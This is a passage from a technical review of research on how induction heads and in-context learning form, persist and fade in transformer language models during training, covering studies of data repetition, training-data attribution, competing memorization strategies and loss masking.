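The first three properties strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. In-context learning emerged only when the data were bursty and had many classes.

Skewed class frequencies allowed one network to both memorize classes and learn from context. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the class with rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, all classes were equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a strong skew, it mostly memorized. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, it did both, memorizing the common classes but never the rare ones. With 12,800 classes, this exponent gives the ten most common classes about 29% of all appearances and the rarer half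 of the classes only 7%.

These experiments measured behaviour and did not look for induction heads. They mostly show which strategy a network learns, not when a circuit forms. The results fit the idea that a good existing solution removes the need for the circuit, since more classes make memorizing harder. But burstiness also makes copying from the context useful more often, which would make the circuit form sooner even without a competing solution.

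### Predicting the date

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox and Nathan Schneider directly studied when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. Most of their models were two-layer versions of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters, which they trained on a billion tokens from the web. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences in each weight update) from 4 to 512 and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

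They dated the emergence of induction heads by fitting three connected straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score among all heads. The lines cover the flat start, the rise and the levelling-off. The emergence point is where the first two lines meet, at the start of the rise and slightly before the model begins to predict repeated tokens correctly.

They fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family with up to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no detectable difference. For batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of updates before emergence is

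$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives $574{,}000 / (2.79 \times 73.5)$, or about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens. The observed average over three runs was about 3,200 updates. Aoyama and colleagues report such averages for six combinations. They label the values as numbers of updates, but the values range only from 2.9 to 4.3 and match the formula only as base-10 logarithms. The table below converts them on that assumption.

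| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula gets the order of magnitude right, but its largest error is almost 60%. The test also isn't independent, because the fit used one of the three runs in each average. The reported correlation of 0.986 between prediction and observation overstates the formula's accuracy because it compares numbers of tokens. The predicted and observed numbers both include the number of tokens per update as a factor, and this varies several thousandfold between models. The formula still did well when the researchers predicted the number of updates for models they had left out of the fit, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation.

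Doubling the batch size is predicted to make induction heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the predicted number of updates by 35% and increases the number of tokens by 30%. Induction heads therefore don't appear after a fixed amount of text, which may help explain why earlier studies placed the change anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

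### How often a repeated word keeps its successor

A longer context puts more tokens into each update, but it also contains more repeated word pairs, such as a first name and surname that occur together twice. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected passages from natural text to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply. When only 30% of the passages had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

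They found no significant effect of repetition on when the rise began, and they attribute the shift in timing to the number of tokens per update. But judging from the statistics, they compared only about seven models, and among those, more repetition tended to go with earlier emergence, so repetition may still affect timing.

They then described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat the cat ran", two of the six words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 0.5.

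The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, imposed chosen values of both numbers on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed only if both numbers were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 they formed, but with the values reversed they didn't, even though both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense for the copy operation, because copying an unreliable successor usually gives the wrong answer. The fitted boundary is

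$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the reliability has to be about 0.37.

This boundary doesn't seem to hold for natural text. By the study's counts, its web text has a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07 in sequences of 64 tokens. The boundary would require a reliability between 0.2 and 0.3 (depending on how one allows for the unconstrained first half of the artificial sequences), yet models trained on this text do form induction heads. One possible reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all words, whereas in real text some words and passages may repeat far more reliably than others. The burstiness that Chan and colleagues studied may therefore matter in ways these two averages don't capture.

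In fully artificial languages, frequent repetition was not enough to produce induction heads either. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head scored well on prefix matching, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. By other measures, some heads in those models still copied the right token, possibly through a different mechanism. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the language also had word categories and a skewed frequency distribution like natural language's.

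Earlier emergence did not always mean a better model. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 made induction heads emerge after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again, while the number of updates before emergence changed less and less. All models were trained on the same billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates. At a batch size of 512, training lasted only about 1,900 updates, and induction heads emerged more than 40% of the way through, compared with about 5% at a batch size of 16.

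### Why repetition can shorten the plateau

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism by which repetition could make induction heads form earlier. They study sparse attention, in which a head attends to only a few of the available tokens, as both heads of the induction circuit do. In their simplest task, a model receives $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers each and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. It must learn both which vector to attend to and which transformation to apply.

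Let $w$ measure how much of the transformation the model has learned, and $a$ how much higher it scores the relevant vector than the others. Early in training, the two change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

Attention and the transformation both start at zero. The transformation begins to improve first, because evenly spread attention already lets through a small part of the relevant vector. Attention has no gradient until $w$ is positive, and from then on each speeds up the other. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$.

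Repetition within a sequence makes the relevant vector easier to find. If the vector appears $R$ times, uniform attention at the start of training gives it $R$ times as much weight, and the plateau becomes about $R$ times shorter.

Repetition across sequences works less directly. Zucchet and colleagues sometimes replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector, with probability $p$. The model quickly learned the transformation for this vector, its attention to the right position improved as a result, and this in turn helped it learn the transformation for all other vectors. The theory predicts that the plateau shortens by a factor of

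$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1 - p)^2}$$

With 64 dimensions, the factor is 1.2 for $p = 0.1$ and about 4 for $p = 0.5$. The plateau was shorter even on test data without the repeated vector.

They also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a task that needs an induction head. The network sees pairs of tokens, then one token again, and has to give its partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, close to the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues derived. It also grew with the number of different tokens, to the power 0.79. Showing the queried token several times in a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and using certain tokens more often across sequences made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led to shortcuts that failed on new data. For example, if the queried token occurs several times, the network can often succeed by choosing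 that token's most frequent partner.

Longer sequences delay the circuit in this task, but longer contexts bring it forward in language models. Aoyama and colleagues suggest, but haven't separately tested, that a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs while making the right earlier token harder to find. The benefits may level off, after which the difficulty of retrieval would outweigh them. The table above gives this some support, because doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the observed number of updates by only about 11%, not the predicted 35%.

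### Tracing a head back to its training samples

These studies changed the properties of whole datasets. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead asked which individual passages in a real training run built an induction head. They estimated each passage's influence, meaning how much the head's copying would improve if that passage counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

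Here $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, and $L(z)$ is the loss on passage $z$. Training on the passage moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse reduces the effect of directions in which the loss curves sharply. The influence is positive if training on the passage moves the weights in a direction that improves copying. To reduce the computation, Chen and colleagues approximated $H$ and included only the head's own weights.

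They applied the method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored about 0.8 to 1.2 million passages for each. The most influential passages were very repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, program code and meaningless strings that repeat a few letters. The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half the total influence. This fits the counts by Aoyama and colleagues, who found that The Pile, the mix of text and code Pythia was trained on, has about five times the reliability of the web text they used for their own models.

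An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues checked it by retraining the models. They kept the original data order and random seeds, but stopped the most influential passages (at most 10% of the total) from changing the weights. This delayed or weakened the induction head, while doing the same to an equal number of random passages had almost no effect. Inserting extra copies of the influential passages made the head form sooner. Passages chosen for one induction head also affected the others. In all cases the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the passages mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

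Simple repetition doesn't explain the whole effect. A control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and similar in other respects, helped less than the passages with high influence. A version of the method that measured only matching, not copying, also chose less effective passages.

### Constant influence and a sudden rise

Chen and colleagues found that influential passages were spread evenly over the training steps they examined, although the induction score rose sharply within that period. This is evidence against a few special passages triggering the phase change, because influential passages would then cluster around it. In the 14-million-parameter model, they also replaced the influential passages of steps 1,400 to 1,500 with passages from earlier or later in training. Replacements from all three periods they tried worked better than random ones.

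The even spread may only reflect how the passages were scored and ordered. The published algorithm takes a single set of weights. If the researchers scored every passage with the same weights, and the training text came in random order, the scores would be spread evenly no matter how the network's sensitivity changed over time. The replacement experiment is better evidence against a unique trigger because it changed the data the network learned from.

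In another test, they randomly masked 95% of the samples during the transition, so that these had no effect on the weights. The induction score still rose. With a batch of 1,024 sequences, about 51 remained in each update. Their gradient points on average in the same direction as the full batch's, but with more noise. By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, a batch one twentieth of the size would need only about three times as many updates to form the circuit. The experiment therefore shows that useful examples are common enough throughout the data for the circuit to form even when most of them are randomly removed.

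Chen and colleagues explain these results with what they call steady accumulation. In their account, training on ordinary text steadily moves the model toward forming the circuit, and the phase change happens by itself after enough tokens. Influential passages contain more of the useful signal, so they make the change happen sooner.

This describes the data well but doesn't explain the threshold. If every passage strengthened the circuit by the same amount, its strength would grow linearly, so something inside the network has to turn a constant signal into a sudden change. The product model does this without a threshold because its factors strengthen each other.

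The stretches of training that Chen and colleagues chose to analyse also say something about order, since each had to cover the formation of the head in question:

| Pythia model | Steps for the previous-token head | Steps for the induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0 to 1,199 | 1,000 to 1,999 |
| 31 million | 0 to 1,099 | 0 to 1,199 |
| 70 million | 0 to 899 | 0 to 999 |
| 160 million | 0 to 699 | 0 to 799 |

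The previous-token head seems to form first, most clearly in the smallest model, although this order again follows partly from how the heads were measured. The table also suggests a limit to the claim that model size is irrelevant. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula predicts that the rise begins at about step 390, but in the smallest model the sharp rise came between steps 1,200 and 2,000. That model has far fewer than 50 million parameters, the size of the smallest model used to fit the formula.

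### What timing can reveal about the circuit

Predictable timing is consistent with both completion and joint growth. Under completion, the timing is predictable if the slowest part of the circuit learns at a steady pace from ordinary text. Under joint growth, the parts strengthen one another, so their starting values and the strength of the signal determine the timing. Neither explanation requires a special passage to trigger the jump. The formula also can't be used to tell whether one part was holding up the rest, because batch size and context length affect every part of the circuit at once.

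Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues come closer to separating the two readings. In their simplest task, repeating one vector directly helps only the transformation, but attention then improves too and helps the model learn the rest, as joint growth predicts. In the task that needs an induction head, both attention layers learned at the same time and the loss fell only once. They suggest that each layer adds to the exponent of 2.25 because the two have to develop together, but they leave this for future work. That the layers learned at the same time is weaker evidence for joint growth, as it was in Reddy's transformer, because accurate attention in the second layer depends on the first.

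Data attribution could provide a more direct test in language models. Chen and colleagues already have separate sets of passages for previous-token heads and induction heads. One could repeat only the passages that help the previous-token head, then measure matching and copying in the later head's weights. Under joint growth, matching and copying should also improve sooner. Under completion, they should develop at their usual pace, and the circuit would form earlier only if the previous-token head had been the slowest part to develop.

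These designs can't rule out reorganisation because they didn't measure what the heads were doing before they joined the circuit. A passage can speed up the formation of an induction head by building it from nothing or by repurposing a head that did something else, and its influence score would be positive in both cases. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the training data weakened some induction heads and strengthened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26. The 14-million-parameter model showed only small changes, mostly in the same direction. So in the larger model, the data affect which heads become induction heads. But this compares separate training runs, so it doesn't show that any head lost an earlier function during a single run.

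## What happens to the circuit after it forms

Following a single training run well past the jump can show whether heads change function. If they do, it is more plausible that heads also changed function at the jump. But this wouldn't prove it, because training can repurpose a finished circuit even if the heads in it had no function before the circuit formed.

### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that networks trained on item-label tasks can develop the ability to learn from context and then lose it if training goes on long enough. Singh and colleagues describe this earlier work as using 12-layer transformers and suggesting that in-weights learning gradually replaces in-context learning. The ability faded more slowly when there were more classes.

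In their 2025 paper on "strategy coopetition" (a game-theory term for rivals that also cooperate), Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each character kept its label throughout training, as in most of the experiments by Chan and colleagues, and every sequence included a labelled image of the character in question. Four tests distinguished copying the label from remembering it:

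| Test | What the network can use |
|---|---|
| Characters get new labels | Only the pairing in the input |
| The character and its label are both missing from the examples | Only memory |
| The label is there, but next to a different character | Memory, helped by seeing the label |
| The two characters' labels are swapped | Either the pairing in the input or memory, which now give opposite answers |

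At first, the network mostly used the pairing in the input, as an induction circuit does. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could also use memorized pairings with the help of a visible label, and its answers in the swapped-label test shifted from the pairing in the input to the memorized one. Its ability to use new pairings then faded.

The donor network in the clamping experiments had ended up with the later strategy. When the right label was in the input but next to the wrong character, the trained network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, the network almost never produced it (0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% by chance), even after training for 16 times as long. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid of memory and context "context-constrained in-weights learning".

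### One layer keeps its job and the other changes

In the hybrid strategy, second-layer heads attend to the label the character had during training, wherever it now appears, and copy it to the output. A one-layer network can also learn these skip-trigrams, but the two-layer network depended heavily on its first layer. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values. Guessing gives 50%. An induction circuit has the same kind of dependence between layers.

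Researchers combined weights from different points in the same run to find out which layer had changed. Snapshots from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they originally had when given the second layer and output weights from the end of training. When the researchers froze the first layer and the embedding at a given point, the network's behaviour barely changed from then on. The shift from one strategy to the other therefore came from the first layer.

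During the induction phase, first-layer heads at a label's position attended to the image before it, but later they attended to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer learned to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, though they couldn't verify this directly. If so, the second layer can go on comparing the current image with what the first layer writes at each label's position, even though that information now comes from memory instead of the preceding image.

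This is a clear change of role within a single run, though it came after the jump. The evidence is weaker for individual heads than for the whole layer, because it was mainly one first-layer head that temporarily attended to the preceding token.

Fading may not be permanent either. In a version with MLP layers and only five images per character, in-context learning faded and then returned. The effect also depends on the architecture. With fixed or rotary position encodings instead of learned ones, the two-layer network without MLP layers didn't develop in-context learning, perhaps because it had difficulty forming previous-token heads.

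### How a rival can help

The clamping experiments showed that a second layer trained for the hybrid strategy can help a new network learn induction. This may explain why induction appears at all in a network that eventually uses the hybrid strategy instead. The network learned induction quickly when both strategies were possible, but struggled when only induction was possible.

Whether the hybrid strategy helps induction form depends on timing. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched it to the usual data, where both strategies work. When they switched early, induction appeared for a while and then faded, but when they switched after the hybrid strategy had fully formed, induction never appeared. The induction circuit therefore has to form before the hybrid strategy has removed most of the error that drives learning.

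Their minimal model extends the product of three vectors from the clamping study. The vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer, $a$ the first layer's role in induction, and $d$ its role in the hybrid strategy. With stars marking the targets, the errors of the two strategies are

$$M_1 = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2, \qquad M_2 = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2$$

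where $\otimes$ forms all the products of the vectors' components. The total loss is

$$L = (M_1 + \mu)\,M_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \rVert^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$$

Because the errors are multiplied, either strategy can lower the loss by itself. The constant $\mu$ leaves some loss even when induction is perfect, so the hybrid strategy is better in the long run. The last term penalizes having both first-layer roles at once. Singh and colleagues gave $d$ eight times as many components as $a$, which makes $d$ slower to learn.

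The gradient for $a$ explains why induction fades:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = M_2\,\frac{\partial M_1}{\partial a} + 2\alpha\,\lVert d \rVert^2 a$$

The first term moves $a$ toward its target, but only in proportion to the hybrid strategy's remaining error. The second term shrinks $a$ as $d$ grows. In the simulations, $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.1. A rough calculation (not in the paper), with $b$ and $c$ already at their targets, shows that $d$ grows to about half its target while $a$ is complete. This reduces $M_2$ to a quarter, so $a$ starts to shrink, which allows $d$ to grow further, until $a$ is gone.

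In most simulations, induction emerged and faded in this way, although some stayed on the initial plateau. The hybrid strategy also briefly got worse as induction formed, which Singh and colleagues hadn't designed the model to show. They then found the same brief worsening in the real network's loss.

If $\mu$ is zero, the hybrid strategy has no long-term advantage, and the strategy that forms first remains. This suggested changing the data, because the network normally had to match two different drawings of the same character, which may put induction at a disadvantage. When the relevant example was identical to the query image, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer, although it had only partly faded in the ordinary 12-layer run. So a circuit's survival can depend on how well it performs compared with a rival, even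 if both have learned the task.

### Rivals that share only the error

Strategies can compete even when they share no parts of the network. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP. Each token contained an item and its label, so the network didn't need a previous-token head. It could either match the final item with an earlier copy and read that copy's label, or memorize the item's label in the MLP.

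With 100 pairs in the context, the network memorized when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 pairs and learned from context when it had far more. Near the threshold, runs from different starting weights usually did one or the other. Nguyen and Reddy argue that larger training sets take longer to memorize, which gives the attention layer time to learn matching first. They favor this over the explanation that the MLP runs out of room to store labels.

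In their simplified model, the MLP and attention contribute separately to the output. Let $\beta$ be the strength of matching, $w$ the strength of copying and $N$ the number of pairs in the context. Early in training, they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w e^\beta$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP. At the start $c_1$ is about one half, and it falls to zero as the MLP memorizes. Both parts of the matching circuit then stop learning, even though nothing has damaged them. In these equations the two parts also depend on each other to grow, since $\beta$ can't change until $w$ is nonzero.

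The model predicts that the circuit forms in a time proportional to $N$, and the experiments confirmed this. The equations of Muşat and colleagues give the same scaling when perfect first-layer attention is supplied, as the combined tokens effectively do here. In separate experiments, the MLP's memorization time grew as the number of pairs to the power of about 0.7. Together, these scalings imply that the number of pairs needed for in-context learning grows as $N^{1.43}$, close to the measured exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises this number by a factor of about 2.7.

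In this network, in-context learning faded only if a penalty on large weights was stronger for the attention layer than for the MLP. Nguyen and Reddy show that, after the circuit forms, the copying strength follows

$$w e^w = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $c_3$ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize. For example, with $\lambda = 0.001$, $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, but only 0.6 when $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001. Once the MLP knows the labels, copying reduces the loss too little to justify its weights.

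This account is compatible with the one by Singh and colleagues. An MLP can store labels without using attention, whereas the two-layer network without MLP layers had to use its attention heads for both strategies. Whether competing strategies share components may therefore depend on which components the architecture has.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied two-layer transformers with MLP layers and found evidence of both a race and a limit on memory. It used Markov chains, as Edelman and colleagues had, but trained each network on a fixed set of $K$ chains with ten states each. A network could use an induction head to count transitions in the context, a method that also works for new chains, or it could identify which training chain had generated the context and use that chain's stored probabilities.

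All the networks began by counting single states. What they learned next depended on $K$:

| Number of chains | What happens after the network has learned to count single states |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold | It memorizes the training chains |
| Between the two thresholds | It suddenly forms an induction head, then later switches to memorized chains |
| Above an upper threshold | It forms an induction head and appears to keep it indefinitely |

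The lower threshold determines whether the circuit appears and depends on which circuit is learned faster, as in the work of Nguyen and Reddy. The upper threshold determines whether the circuit lasts, and Gibson and colleagues attribute it to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve. As $K$ approaches the upper threshold, the induction phase gets longer, lasting roughly four times as long each time the remaining distance halves.

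The two layers also change differently than in the image task. In the first layer, attention to the preceding state is high whether the network uses an induction head or recalls a memorized chain from its transitions. In the second layer, the induction head attends selectively, while the memorizing circuit spreads its attention widely. The first layer can therefore keep its role while the second changes, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found, so neither part of the induction circuit seems to be inherently fixed.

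### Tasks that the model has to infer

An induction head can't supply an answer that isn't in the input. If a prompt lists "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" and then asks about Egypt, the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals. To study this, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) adapted Reddy's item-label task in *Beyond Induction Heads*. They used three tasks, each with its own labels for the same 64 items. The network saw four labelled examples from one task and had to label a fifth item that wasn't among them.

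With one head in each of two attention layers, the network improved in three steps:

| Circuit | Accuracy | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | 30–40% | From the final item to itself | From the final item to itself |
| Uses only the example labels | About 75% | From the final item to the labels | From the final item to itself |
| Uses whole examples | 100% | From each label to the item before it | From the final item to the labels |

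The first circuit has memorized each item's possible labels but doesn't identify which task applies. The last circuit combines each item with its label, then uses these pairs to identify the task. Its first layer has the same function as a previous-token head, but its second layer gathers information from all the examples rather than copying one label.

The middle circuit is less obvious, because it ignores which label belongs to which item. It works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, and the final item has label X in one and Y in the other. If no two items share a label within a task and Y appears among the examples, Y must belong to another item, so the answer is X. With $K$ items and four examples, the formula that Minegishi and colleagues derive simplifies to an accuracy of

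$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula predicts an accuracy of 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. A network allowed to form only the middle circuit closely matched these predictions. The circuit's advantage shrinks as the number of items grows, which explains why networks with 128 or 256 items skipped this step. The middle circuit also improved accuracy when the labels were shuffled among the examples. Something similar may explain why language models often do well even when the examples in a prompt have the wrong labels.

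Whether heads must change roles depends partly on how many there are. With only one head per layer, a new circuit has to reuse the old heads. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, one set continued to ignore the examples, while the other eventually used all of them. Accuracy then rose without obvious steps. But the second set still went through the middle circuit first, and its attention changed abruptly even though accuracy didn't.

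These results show that in-context learning can develop in several steps and that the first half of an induction circuit can serve other purposes. They don't show that an induction circuit forms first, because neither of the two earlier circuits is an induction circuit.

### Which heads support learning from examples

The strongest claim Olsson and colleagues made in 2022 was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. Their evidence for large models was a correlation between induction heads and the improvement in prediction from token 50 to token 500. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mainly measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gets a new case right after ten examples of a task.

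One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts' examples, inserted the recorded output into the model, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score are mostly different heads. In seven of the models the two groups don't overlap at all, and in the others the overlap is 5 to 15%. But in most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high by function-vector score. Removing strong induction heads can therefore accidentally damage the function-vector mechanism.

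To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each head's output with its average, for between 1 and 20% of the heads:

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the gain between tokens 50 and 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Close to that of removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger of the two in models above 345 million parameters |
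| Function-vector heads | A large drop | The smaller of the two in models above 345 million parameters |

The 2022 claim is therefore better supported for the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured than for learning a task from examples. Even on the original measure, the difference between the two kinds of head shrinks as models get larger. In the smallest model, both kinds matter about equally for few-shot accuracy, so conclusions from small models may not apply to larger ones. The test leaves intact any heads that score high as both kinds, so it isolates what each mechanism contributes separately but doesn't measure how much those heads contribute.

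Induction heads appear much earlier in training than function-vector heads, and many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores. In one example, a head's induction score declined as its function-vector score rose. Yin and Steinhardt never found a function-vector head turning into an induction head. They suggest that induction makes the more abstract function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and that this mechanism then replaces induction in those heads.

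This is evidence that reuse happens in language models as well as in small networks built for one task. But it can't show that a head needs to perform induction first, since a head that is good at finding relevant earlier tokens might suit either job.

### Training with little reward for copying

To test whether induction is a necessary step, researchers have to suppress it during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* does this with a loss-masking method called HAPAX. When a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats in the context, HAPAX excludes the prediction of the repeated pair's second token from the loss. This removed 31.7% of the predictions from the loss in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 41.7 billion tokens.

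HAPAX greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Another model, whose loss ignored the same number of randomly chosen predictions, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal can't explain the difference. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly and at some point exceeded 0.8. Under HAPAX, only one head's score exceeded 0.8, and it rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

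The researchers then gave the models 34 tasks with answers that a model can't normally find by copying, such as translating a word or naming a capital. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have few possible answers, and the right one may appear among the examples by chance, so a second version of the test excluded examples that contained it.

| Model size and test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
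|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, standard test | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion, correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion, standard test | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion, correct answer excluded from the examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Excluding the correct answer from the examples makes HAPAX look better, because copying an answer from them is then always wrong. When the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the exclusion lowered the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model's score from 64.6% to 2.7%. Translation is a fairer comparison, since the exclusion makes no difference there. HAPAX still did slightly better, at 6.1% compared with 4.3%, though both results are poor. On tasks where the answer was in the prompt, HAPAX usually did worse.

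The timing is also evidence against the idea that the phase change brings a general ability to learn from context. In two additional runs, the gain between tokens 50 and 500 peaked at step 1,600 under ordinary training. But accuracy on the 34 tasks, with answers excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 under both kinds of training, then rose. The ordinary model showed no sudden jump in the gain when it was measured only at positions where copying can't help, so the 2022 measure mostly tracked copying.

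Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX and remained important for these tasks, so a model doesn't seem to need the usual burst of induction heads first. It might still need a few, because HAPAX left one strong prefix-matching head and some weaker ones. The main results also come from a single run at each size, and the absolute accuracies are low.

Previous-token heads may be harder to do without. Removing just two of them reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, though the HAPAX models were less sensitive. This result and the task-inference circuit that Minegishi and colleagues found both suggest that other forms of in-context learning use the early part of the induction circuit even when they don't need the later part.

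Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to suppress induction more directly. When they penalized the usual attention pattern, the model still learned to copy by attending one position further along, where a previous-token head could have written the token it needed. In a 160-million-parameter model, they randomly reinitialized any head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. Training produced new induction heads, eventually about three times as many as usual. So as long as copying is useful, training can rebuild the circuit from other heads or find another way to copy.

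A final experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* looks at where such heads come from. The researchers took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from step 5,000 of the ordinary run and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most also ranked among the strongest at the end of training. The effect is small, but these heads already tended slightly to match prefixes before training. Random starting weights may therefore partly determine which heads become induction heads, even if those heads do something else first.
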